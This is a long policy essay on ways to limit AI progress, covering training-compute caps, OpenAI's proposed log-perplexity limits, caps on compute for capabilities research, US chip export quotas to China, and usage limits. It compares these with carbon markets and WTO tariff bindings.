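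This gain is partly one-off. Compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months when the article was published. At that rate, a stage that starts at a tenth of pre-training compute matches it within five months. After that, a developer at the cap can expand reasoning training only by cutting further into pre-training, which produces the strong base model that reasoning training needs. How strong that model must be is disputed. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already strong enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build smarter systems despite a limit on pre-training.

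A training cap doesn't restrict inference compute unless it comes with something like Aguirre's separate speed limit. A model that solves a hard problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. If a program can check the answers, as with some software or formal proofs, the user needs only one success. Making 50 attempts takes 50 times as much inference compute as making one, but no extra training. The method works much less well for a business plan or a medical diagnosis, where nobody can easily tell which of the 50 answers is right.

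Companies have a lot of compute for inference. Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to it. Companies can also improve a model without further training compute by giving it better tools. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a Claude model much better at programming by connecting it to outside software, and OpenAI's o3 scored much higher when it could use tools.

These routes could also spread frontier work beyond the few companies that can afford the largest runs. In early 2025, Caputo expected many more companies to produce frontier models if pre-training stopped being the main source of progress. Inspectors would then have to watch more companies, and the size of a run would be a weaker indicator of which ones mattered.

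### Whether better methods need larger runs

The arithmetic above is based on efficiency continuing to rise at the same pace under a cap. Supporters of a cap can reply that limiting large runs would also slow research on efficiency, because researchers discover better methods by training models, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for part of this. Earlier research implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations in small models and added published estimates for others, but these explained a gain of less than 100x. Most of the remaining gain came from innovations that help more as models grow, especially the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network,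 to the transformers that nearly all language models now use.

Suppose a new method is worth 2x at 10^22 FLOP and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It would be worth 32x at 10^26 FLOP and 64x at 10^27. A developer held at 10^26 would get no more than 32x from it. Some of the 3x yearly gain that Ho and colleagues measured may therefore have come from using the same methods in ever larger runs, and that part would stop under a cap.

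Researchers may not need runs above the cap to find new methods. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow even experiments larger than GPT-4's training run, and it wouldn't limit how many a company could do. A company with 5 × 10^27 FLOP to use in a year could do fifty runs at the cap or 5,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP. The final training run can be a small part of a company's research compute, as GPT-4.5's was, so a company that gave up its largest run could still do nearly all of its experiments and use the freed chips for more.

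Total compute for experiments probably matters more to AI progress than the size of the largest experiment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. The company noted that the rise coincided with more available compute and wider use of Codex, its coding agent, so the figures can't separate their effects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled between March and October, from 23% to 46%. Agents that can design and run experiments need chips to run them on, which makes total compute a more likely bottleneck, but a cap on single runs doesn't limit it.

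Anthropic's 2026 models, most of which McCandlish places below 10^26 FLOP, also suggest that much progress is possible at that scale. But Anthropic may have used larger models of its own to develop them, for instance as teachers, and a cap would have ruled those larger models out. A cap would probably reduce yearly efficiency gains, and reduce them more the longer the cap lasted, as developers used up the methods already proven in bigger runs. Nobody has measured how large the reduction would be.

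### What OpenAI's log-perplexity figures show

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of the 13 base models (models before post-training) that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, a rare record of one company's pre-training. OpenAI tested each model on the same held-out data from its own codebase.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how log-perplexity is calculated. For each token in the test data, the calculation takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, meaning the one that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of these values. If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3, or about 0.92. The typical probability in the table is the probability that would give the same log-perplexity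 if the model assigned it to every correct token.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Next window | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

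Log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5, and then fell steeply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR written with Tom Cunningham, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. On their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

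The flat stretch is more useful for judging a cap. If post-training produced most of OpenAI's progress in those years, as Mowshowitz concludes, a limit that froze pre-training at GPT-4's level in 2023 would still have allowed most of that progress. The steep part shows that pre-training can still improve quickly, so the same limit in 2026 would have held developers back much more.

The figures plot log-perplexity against dates, so they cannot show how much of this depended on larger runs. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training FLOP. Better algorithms let a smaller run reach the same score, so two models with equal scores may have used very different amounts of compute. OpenAI's explanation of the recent fall in log-perplexity doesn't separate the effect of research from that of more compute.

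According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible. One potential problem is that OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the scores were adjusted for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into, say, 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well has the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so its score rises from 0.91 to 1.01. Without an adjustment, the switch could have hidden a real improvement in the flat years, in which case post-training accounts for less of the progress. It wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

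The content of the test data may matter too. A developer that added more code to its training data could lower its model's score on a test made of code without improving the model much at anything else.

### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

Pachocki has proposed common limits that would be based partly on this measure. He expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He has not proposed that range as the first limit, but if developers adopted it, it would be another limit that current models have not reached. A model at 0.8 would reach 0.7 in about eight months at the rate of improvement since February, or in four and a half years at the earlier rate.

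A large advantage of limiting perplexity instead of compute is that better pre-training algorithms can't get around the limit. A developer that triples its training efficiency moves as far towards the limit as one that triples the size of its run. A fixed compute cap becomes less restrictive over the years in the efficiency table, but a fixed perplexity limit would not weaken in the same way for pre-training.

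Mint's *Explained* lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. One is that developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare. Another is that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It matters only because improvements in it tend to bring new abilities, and OpenAI's own history shows that nobody could predict which ability would appear at which score. According to Free Press Journal, the model that began to produce what Pachocki called groundbreaking mathematics was at about 0.76, well before the window he is worried about.

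His third caveat is that perplexity does not measure progress outside pre-training. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering, makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.

The fourth is that log-perplexity has an unknown floor. Text is never fully predictable, so no model can reach zero. As models approach the floor, smaller improvements in the score correspond to larger gains in ability. If the floor were 0.6 (an invented figure), going from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error, and going from 0.7 to 0.65 would remove half of what was left. Limits set at equal intervals would then allow increasingly large gains in ability, the opposite of what a cautious regulator would want.

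Scores are hard to compare across companies because their tokenizers differ. In a LessWrong post, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two companies' models predict a text equally well, but one company's tokenizer splits it into 100 tokens and the other's into 130. If the first model scores 0.8, the second scores about 0.62, so a common limit of 0.7 would permit the first model and forbid the second.

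Several OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. A regulator could indeed make it by dividing the total error by the number of characters in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Davidmanheim objects more to how the proposal was made. He thinks a company that wants a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair to them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks the companies' scores aren't directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

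### Progress that developers find but cannot use

If a limit forbids better base models but allows research on how to build them, companies will keep discovering methods that they aren't allowed to use. Larsen and colleagues call this accumulation of unused methods an overhang. Another company or country could steal the methods, or a company could start using them all at once if governments relaxed the limit or the company broke it. AI might then quickly get close to where it would have been without the limit.

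The size and makeup of the unused gain that builds up under a limit depend on what the limit restricts. Suppose that for two years, the compute available for a training run grows 2.5x a year and efficiency improves 3x a year. A cap on the size of runs forbids only the larger run, so developers can keep advancing by using the better methods in runs at the cap, and only the growth in compute, about 6x, remains unused when the cap ends. A limit on perplexity that already binds prevents developers from using either the larger run or the better pre-training methods, so the unused gain is about 56x.

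Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argues for limiting AI research itself, because under a perplexity limit methods would accumulate until, say, China stole them, which would probably end the slowdown. Larsen and colleagues share much of this worry but still favour the limit. They argue that an overhang makes a temporary delay harmful only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and that governments might keep the limit in place or lift it gradually. Allowing post-training to continue also reduces the overhang somewhat. They would like the proposal much better if it also restricted research on pre-training algorithms.

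### Cutting the compute for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable, whatever the size of its training runs. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. California's expert panel suggested a similar but narrower limit on AI-run research.

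Each company would log all its computing jobs, including who started each one, which chips it ran on and what data it used. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work would include experimenting on algorithms, preparing training data, training better models, and using AI internally to support any of these. Research that improves both safety and capabilities would also count. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check.

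In one sample disclosure, from before any slowdown, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to safeguards against misuse, and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% goes to serving customers whose conversations the company later uses for training. The 66% in the headline example is this 2% plus the 64% for capabilities research.

This limit is below current use, so a company in the example would have to cut its capabilities work by 70% on the day the rule took effect. It couldn't make up for the cut with many small experiments, more reinforcement learning or more AI agents in its laboratory, because all of those count towards the 20%. It could still use its researchers' ideas, and it would have a strong reason to choose experiments more carefully.

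It is uncertain how much a 70% cut would slow research. OpenAI reports that when it asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. If the answers are accurate, losing 70% of that compute would hurt considerably more than losing the agents, which the researchers use heavily. But answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, and the agents have been improving quickly.

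The plan's most obvious weakness is its definition of capabilities work. Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp line is hard to draw, but they accept some vagueness as long as companies can't use the exempt compute for work that greatly improves capabilities. They also warn that a company could misclassify research or move it to outside computing without anyone lying, because people tend to interpret rules in their own favour.

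Capping capabilities work at a fixed share of a company's compute also allows more of that work as the company buys chips. If total compute grows 2.5x a year, between the rates implied by OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans, a company cut from 66% to 20% would have as much compute for capabilities work as before the cut after about 16 months, and the amount would keep growing at the old rate. To hold capabilities compute at its level just after the cut, regulators would have to lower the share to 8% after one year and 3.2% after two. A company that abandoned the limit at any point could more than triple its capabilities compute by moving back chips that were serving customers.

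## Limits on chip exports and on access to models

Governments and companies also limit who may buy AI chips and who may use finished models. These limits raise the same question as a cap on training, and one of them can be compared with actual use. In 2026 the United States allowed Nvidia to sell China a large quota of its H200 chips, but Chinese companies received only a small part of it, so the quota itself did little to limit sales. The wider export controls probably still constrained Chinese developers.

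### The H200 quota

The H200 is a powerful chip for training and running AI models, two generations behind Nvidia's best. Until January 2026, US officials reviewed applications to export it to China with a presumption of denial, which is close to a cap of zero. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, then issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which officials judge each application separately. For each type of chip, an exporter may send China and Macau at most half the computing power it has shipped to US customers since the chip's launch.

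The think tank CNAS estimated this limit in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). It estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85% of them (1.7 million) in the United States, so China could buy half that number, or 850,000. Including a comparable AMD chip raised the limit to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. US buyers had mostly moved on to newer chips, so CNAS didn't expect the limit to rise much. It also regarded the rule as a statement of current policy, because the government can approve exports above the limit at any time.

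| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Exporters sought permission to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Limit, as CNAS estimated it | About 890,000 |
| US government approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Each of several large Chinese internet companies had obtained | About 10,000 |

The figures for applications and approvals come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). On paper, the licences nearly used up the limit, but the comparison is approximate because the committee counted chips of different types, while CNAS converted all chips to H200 equivalents.

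Far fewer chips were delivered than licensed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) warns against treating all of that as H200 revenue. Even if it all were, it would amount to 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each, or 9% of the number licensed. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but didn't explain why.

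The chips in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with this account. At $30,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $18 billion. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler said in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Either Nvidia had not booked most of the chips as sales to China, or one of the figures is wrong. The headroom for H200s was about 1.4 if chips stored in Hong Kong count as exports to China, and probably above 10 if only the chips that Nvidia reported selling count.

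### Why China bought so few

Chinese import policy seems to explain most of the shortfall. CNAS describes reports from January that Chinese customs officials had told agents H200s could not enter the country, and that the government had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. By May, about ten Chinese firms had US permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The chips in Hong Kong were stuck there because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Beijing wants to depend less on American technology, and keeping H200s out helps Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei.

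The American terms may have contributed. The US government required the chips to pass through the United States so that it could collect a 25% tariff, and a laboratory would also test them there. Engadget reports that this requirement made Beijing worry about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips. The licence conditions also require exporters to describe how buyers screen their customers and to list foreign users who would access the chips remotely.

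Chinese buyers wanted these conditions eased, though they might have bought under the original ones if Beijing had let them. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, said that he had shown a draft to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, collected their edits and passed on their position to US officials, according to the Republican majority's account of his interview in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

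In January, supply looked like a serious obstacle to exports. The factories that make Nvidia's chips and memory were already short of capacity, so CNAS doubted that the company could credibly promise not to delay American orders. In November, 600,000 finished chips were in storage, and manufacturing was no longer keeping them from Chinese buyers.

Weak demand is an even less likely explanation, because exporters applied to ship 3.4 million chips. Those applications may overstate what buyers wanted, because the bureau estimates that the basic form takes only about half an hour, and an exporter that expects partial approval has reason to request more chips than its buyers want. But Chinese AI companies call the chip shortage the critical bottleneck to their progress, according to CNAS.

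Several limits applied to the same sales, so

chips delivered = the smallest of what buyers want, what factories supply, what Washington licenses and what Beijing admits

Of these limits, only the smallest has a shadow price above zero, meaning that raising it slightly would change the outcome. In 2026 that was apparently Beijing's limit on imports, which left part of the American quota unused. If Washington had doubled its quota, more chips might have piled up in Hong Kong. But Beijing could lift its limit, and if demand were then anywhere near 3.4 million chips, the American quota would bind at once.

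### What the unused quota says about the wider controls

The H200 quota is only one part of US export controls. Washington still bars Nvidia's better Blackwell and Rubin chips from China altogether, and a company that cannot import an H200 may still badly want a Blackwell. The unsold H200s therefore don't show that China doesn't need American chips or that export controls achieve little.

Some Chinese companies apparently found ways to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips. US officials and news reports have claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI trained models on them. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models that also suggest this. On 16 November the US government issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia's chips remotely through data centres in other countries.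 Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". He has a commercial interest in looser rules, but the rule would be unlikely to set his industry back if Chinese companies had no use for those chips.

Nvidia's total sales might not show this effect. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rule could cut the company's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. But Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. If she is right, the rule does serious harm to Nvidia's Chinese customers while barely reducing its revenue.

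The unused quota was also large. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* (2026), a brief from a research institute, estimates that using all of it would have raised China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. Beijing's refusal therefore seems to have deprived Chinese developers of a lot of computing power, and it seems to be weak evidence that they already had enough chips.

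### The AI Diffusion rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule, published in January 2025, would have set quotas on chip exports to most of the world. Close allies would have had no national quota, while China and some other countries would have faced a presumption of denial. Each remaining country, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, would have had the same allocation for 2025 to 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) puts that allocation at 790 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, which lets officials add up different chips.

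At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s would do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in six months. A developer that controlled a country's whole allocation could therefore have done a training run three times California's threshold.

The effective limit was higher than the stated allocation. Officials would presume approval up to the allocation and denial beyond it (ArentFox Schiff, *The Parting Blow*). A government could get up to twice its allocation by committing to protect the chips, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Companies could also apply for trusted status, so that their imports would not count toward the national total. For example, the Emirati technology company G42 could gain much higher limits this way, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

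There is almost no public information on how much of these allocations countries used. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) promised a running total for each country. Its dashboard counted exports from 1 January 2025, and the page's last listed update was on 15 January, so it covered two weeks at most.

A worldwide average would have been misleading anyway. Suppose that 145 countries each imported 2,000 H100s and five others each imported their full allocation of 50,000. Average imports would be 3,600 chips per country, or about 7% of the allocation, but the limit could still block a large data centre in each of the five.

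The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted two publicly available models above that level. Developers needed a licence only if they wanted to move their weights abroad, and the count is not evidence of how many wanted to.

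Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. The delay was meant to give them time to study the rule and comment on it, according to the text in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It also gave opponents four months to fight the rule under a new president. Zipp's *The Final Countdown* (2025) reports that one large chipmaker, which it does not name, called the controls "misguided". By contrast, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) strongly supported the rule as a way to compete with China and reduce smuggling, and asked the government to strengthen it.

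The Commerce Department announced the withdrawal on 13 May, two days before the compliance date (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The Associated Press described it as a response to complaints from the technology industry and other countries (PBS NewsHour, *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets*, 2025).

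The complaints suggest that some sellers and buyers expected the rule to burden them before any country had reached its allocation. They don't show that the quotas were the reason, because the rule also imposed licensing and security requirements that a company could object to at any level of sales.

Officials told enforcement staff not to apply the AI diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). They had still not formally repealed it when the H200 policy appeared in early 2026, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes. For months, the quotas remained in the regulations but did not limit how many chips a country could import.

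### Limits on using models

In 2025 Anthropic introduced weekly limits on Claude subscriptions and said they would affect only a small share of subscribers. Such limits can still reduce total use a lot if the subscribers who reach them would otherwise have used Claude far more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 subscribers may each use a model for up to 40 hours a week. The limit doesn't affect 950 of them, who use the model for four hours on average, but it stops the other 50 at 40 hours. Average use is 5.8 hours, about 15% of the limit. The table shows two versions of this case that differ only in how long the 50 heavy users would have continued without the limit.

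| | They want slightly more | They want far more |
|---|---|---|
| Average use under the limit | 5.8 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Share of subscribers at the limit | 5% | 5% |
| What each heavy user would use without it | 42 hours | 100 hours |
| Total use without the limit | 5,900 hours | 8,800 hours |
| Reduction caused by the limit | 2% | 34% |

Average use is the same in both versions and would suggest that the limit is generous. The share of users who reach the limit is more informative because it shows that the limit affects some people, but it doesn't show how much use the limit prevents. That also depends on how much more those users want. If the provider sells extra use, their purchases partly show this, and the price they pay is the least that the extra hours are worth to them. The share also leaves out people who ration their use to avoid running out or who move to a competitor.

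OpenAI places a different kind of limit on GPT-6 Astra by offering the model's strongest cyber functions only to selected testers. Everyone else has a limit of zero, so their use is zero however much they want those functions. Applications for access and refused requests would be better signs of demand than use, though the H200 applications show why requests that are easy to make should be interpreted with caution.

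The share of affected users is also a poor measure of this restriction's value, because it is meant to prevent harm. If one excluded user in 100,000 would have used the functions for a serious attack, stopping that person could justify the restriction even if nobody else wanted the functions. The restriction would achieve much less if the attacker could get the same help from another company's model.

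## What happened when other fields set limits above actual use

Governments have set limits at or above actual use in other fields for decades, long enough for researchers to measure the results. Carbon markets in Europe and the northeastern United States began with caps above actual emissions. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise maximum tariffs that are often higher than the ones they charge. The 1972 SALT I agreement froze American and Soviet missile launchers at about existing numbers, but both countries could still put more warheads on each missile. None of these limits works quite like a cap on training compute, and how much we can learn from each depends on the differences.

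### Europe's carbon market

The European Union's Emissions Trading System started in 2005 and covered about 12,000 power plants and factories. A plant must hand in one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Governments gave out most of the early permits free, and plants could trade them. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, a plant without enough permits paid a penalty of €40 for each tonne not covered.

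Nobody knew how scarce the permits were until the first year's emissions data appeared in spring 2006. Plants had emitted 2,007 million tonnes but had received permits for 2,088 million, 4% more than they emitted. As the first countries published their figures, the price of a permit fell from €29.20 to €13.35 in four days, according to *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006). In 2007 it was below €0.20, according to the French research institute Ifri.

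A surplus can mean that governments set the cap too high, or that plants cut their emissions because permits were expensive. To distinguish between these explanations, Ellerman and Buchner estimated what emissions would have been without the scheme. They took the 2,078 million tonnes that the plants had reported for the years around 2002 and adjusted for economic growth and the gradual fall in emissions per unit of output, which together raised the figure by 3.5% to 2,150 million. Actual emissions were 144 million tonnes lower than this estimate.

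The estimate's main weakness is the old emissions data, which plants had a reason to inflate because they expected their free permits to depend on the emissions they reported. If true emissions had been 6.4% lower than reported, almost the whole estimated cut would disappear. Ellerman and Buchner thought a bias that large was unlikely and concluded that the scheme had probably cut emissions by 50 to 200 million tonnes.

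| Assumption | Cut in 2005, million tonnes | Emissions without the scheme | Permits compared with that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data 6.4% too high | 8 | 2,014 | 74 more |
| Half the unadjusted cut | 72 | 2,079 | 9 more |
| Old data accurate | 144 | 2,150 | 62 fewer |

In the last row, the cap was below what plants would otherwise have emitted, so it would have been binding even though actual emissions ended up below it. In the other two rows, it was slack. Governments also held back about 85 million permits that year for new plants, auctions and other purposes, and adding those would make the cap slack in all three rows.

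Even so, plants had paid up to about €30 for a permit because they believed permits were scarce. If the cap was too high, as seems likely, they cut emissions in response to a shortage that didn't exist. A limit can therefore change what firms do if they expect it to bind, even if it never does.

Later research on individual firms gives this some support. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compared French manufacturers in the scheme with similar ones outside it. The scheme reduced emissions from the firms it covered by 14% in the first phase and 16% in the second, mainly because they bought more efficient equipment. The paper also cites studies that found a reduction in Norway but none in Germany or Lithuania.

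The French firms did not cut emissions early, however. Between the scheme's announcement in 2000 and its launch in 2005, their emissions changed about as much as those of firms outside it, and the estimate rules out an early cut of more than about 3.5%. This is some evidence that companies don't adjust years before a limit takes effect. But governments gave out free permits based on firms' recent emissions, so a firm that cut early risked receiving fewer.

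### Why a surplus permit can still have a price

If plants can save permits for later years, today's price depends on what they expect a permit to be worth in the future. While there is a surplus,

price today ≈ expected future price / (1 + r)^T

where r is the yearly discount rate and T is the number of years until permits become scarce. Suppose every plant has enough permits this year, but traders see a 60% chance that a permit will cost €30 in five years and a 40% chance that it will be worthless. At a discount rate of 8%, a permit is worth 0.6 × €30 / 1.08^5 today, or about €12. A plant that can avoid emitting a tonne for €8 gains by doing so and selling the permit, although nobody is short of permits yet.

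Plants couldn't use permits from Europe's first phase after 2007, so any surplus became worthless at the end of that year. In 2006 and 2007, these permits lost nearly all their value, while contracts for second-phase permits, which also allowed a plant to emit one tonne but in later years, stayed between €15 and €20. *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions*, a statistical study of these prices, found that French and Polish bans on saving permits helped to explain the low first-phase price.

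Colmer and colleagues found that French firms cut emissions most around the end of the first phase and the start of the second. First-phase permits cost almost nothing then, so the price at the time can't explain the cuts. Firms may have been preparing for the second phase, or equipment they had ordered when permits were expensive may have just come into use.

From 2008, plants could save permits from one phase to the next. By January 2013 the surplus had reached 2.1 billion permits, according to the environmental group EDF (2015), enough to cover all the emissions of 2005. Permits still cost about €5 each in most of the following years, and the price rose to about €20 in late 2018 after the EU moved to reduce the surplus.

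Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, compared emissions from the sectors in the scheme with a statistical estimate of what they would have been without it. They found a reduction of 11.5%, or about 1.2 billion tonnes, between 2008 and 2016. Actual emissions fall clearly below the estimate only from about 2008, which fits the view that the first phase achieved little. They argue that firms cut emissions despite low prices because they believed the EU would eventually make emitting expensive. That is plausible, but their data cover emissions, not firms' expectations, and even a price of €5 a tonne gives firms a reason to make the cheapest cuts.

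A cap on training runs creates no such price. A developer that uses 10^26 FLOP under a cap of 10^27 can't save the other nine-tenths for a later run or sell it to a rival, so the cap gives it no reason to make its run smaller. A power plant, by contrast, gains from every tonne it doesn't emit. An expected limit could still affect plans for data centres, but it wouldn't make today's training runs more expensive. In this respect, a training cap set well above current use resembles the first-phase permits at the end of 2007.

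### An American cap that followed emissions down

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power plants in several northeastern US states, began in 2009 with a much looser cap. Emissions averaged 126 million tons a year from 2009 to 2011, according to officials' figures reproduced by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2012). They fell to 92 million in 2012, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The cap that year was 165 million, about 1.8 times actual emissions. Emissions fell mainly because the region was using more natural gas, according to UPI's *U.S. multi-state group to lower emissions* (2013).

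The cap didn't force any plant to emit less, but each ton still carried a small charge because the states sold permits at auction and set a minimum price. Cunningham (2013), in a blog post, gives the minimum as $1.98 a ton and says that some companies bought permits because they thought they might need them later. At that price, permits for all of the region's 2012 emissions would have cost about $180 million.

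In February 2013 the states agreed on a plan to cut the 2014 cap by 45%, to 91 million tons (RGGI, 2013). The cap would then fall by 2.5% a year until 2020. Companies could have avoided the new limit by using permits they had saved during the years of surplus, so the states planned to adjust later caps for those savings (RGGI, *Recommendations Summary*, 2013).

The new cap was almost equal to emissions in 2012, and the EIA thought it was not yet clear whether the cap would reduce emissions much. In 2015 emissions were again 6% below the cap, according to the Acadia Center (2016), an advocacy group that supports the programme. The states have continued to tighten the cap. Their latest revision lowers the 2027 cap from 75.7 million tons to 69.8 million, according to RGGI.

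A loose cap can therefore become a stricter one. The states already had auctions, emissions reports and a legal requirement to hold permits, so they could tighten the system just by lowering the cap. This was unusually easy, though, because emissions had already fallen for other reasons and RGGI expected the new cap to raise electricity bills by only about 1%.

Training compute has been rising, so a government that lowered a cap of 10^27 FLOP to the size of today's largest run would forbid the larger runs that developers want to do next, and it should expect much more resistance. A loose cap also doesn't guarantee that every participant stays. New Jersey had left the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative by the time its 165 million ton emissions cap began in 2012, according to C2ES (2013), a climate policy group.

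### Tariff ceilings

The best evidence that a limit set above actual use can change behaviour comes from trade. When a WTO member "binds" the tariff on a product, it promises not to charge more than a certain rate. A country that charges 5% might bind the tariff at 15%, so it could triple the tariff without breaking its promise. The ceiling doesn't constrain the tariff the country charges today, but it limits how high a tariff foreign exporters could face later.

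Suppose an exporter must spend $1 million on distributors and product approvals before it can sell in that country, and can't recover the money if it leaves. It will earn $1.2 million if the tariff stays at 5%, $0.9 million if the tariff rises to 15% and nothing if it rises to 40%. The exporter thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the government will later raise the tariff as far as it can.

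| Highest possible tariff | Expected earnings | Does the exporter enter? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (no binding) | 2/3 × $1.2 million + 1/3 × $0 = $0.8 million | No |
| 15% (bound) | 2/3 × $1.2 million + 1/3 × $0.9 million = $1.1 million | Yes |

The tariff is 5% in both rows when the exporter decides, so it enters the market only because of the promise. Uncertainty can also delay exporters that expect a profit, because if they wait, they may find out before they spend the money whether the tariff will rise. The level of the ceiling still matters, since a binding at 40%, the rate the exporter already feared, would change nothing in this example.

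Handley (2014), in *Exporting under trade policy uncertainty*, tested this argument with detailed data on Australian imports. He modeled how exporters of differing productivity decide when to pay the cost of entry, and used the model to measure uncertainty for each product. He then examined whether products with less uncertainty attracted more exporters. He estimated that growth in the number of exporter-product combinations would have been 7% lower without the WTO commitments.

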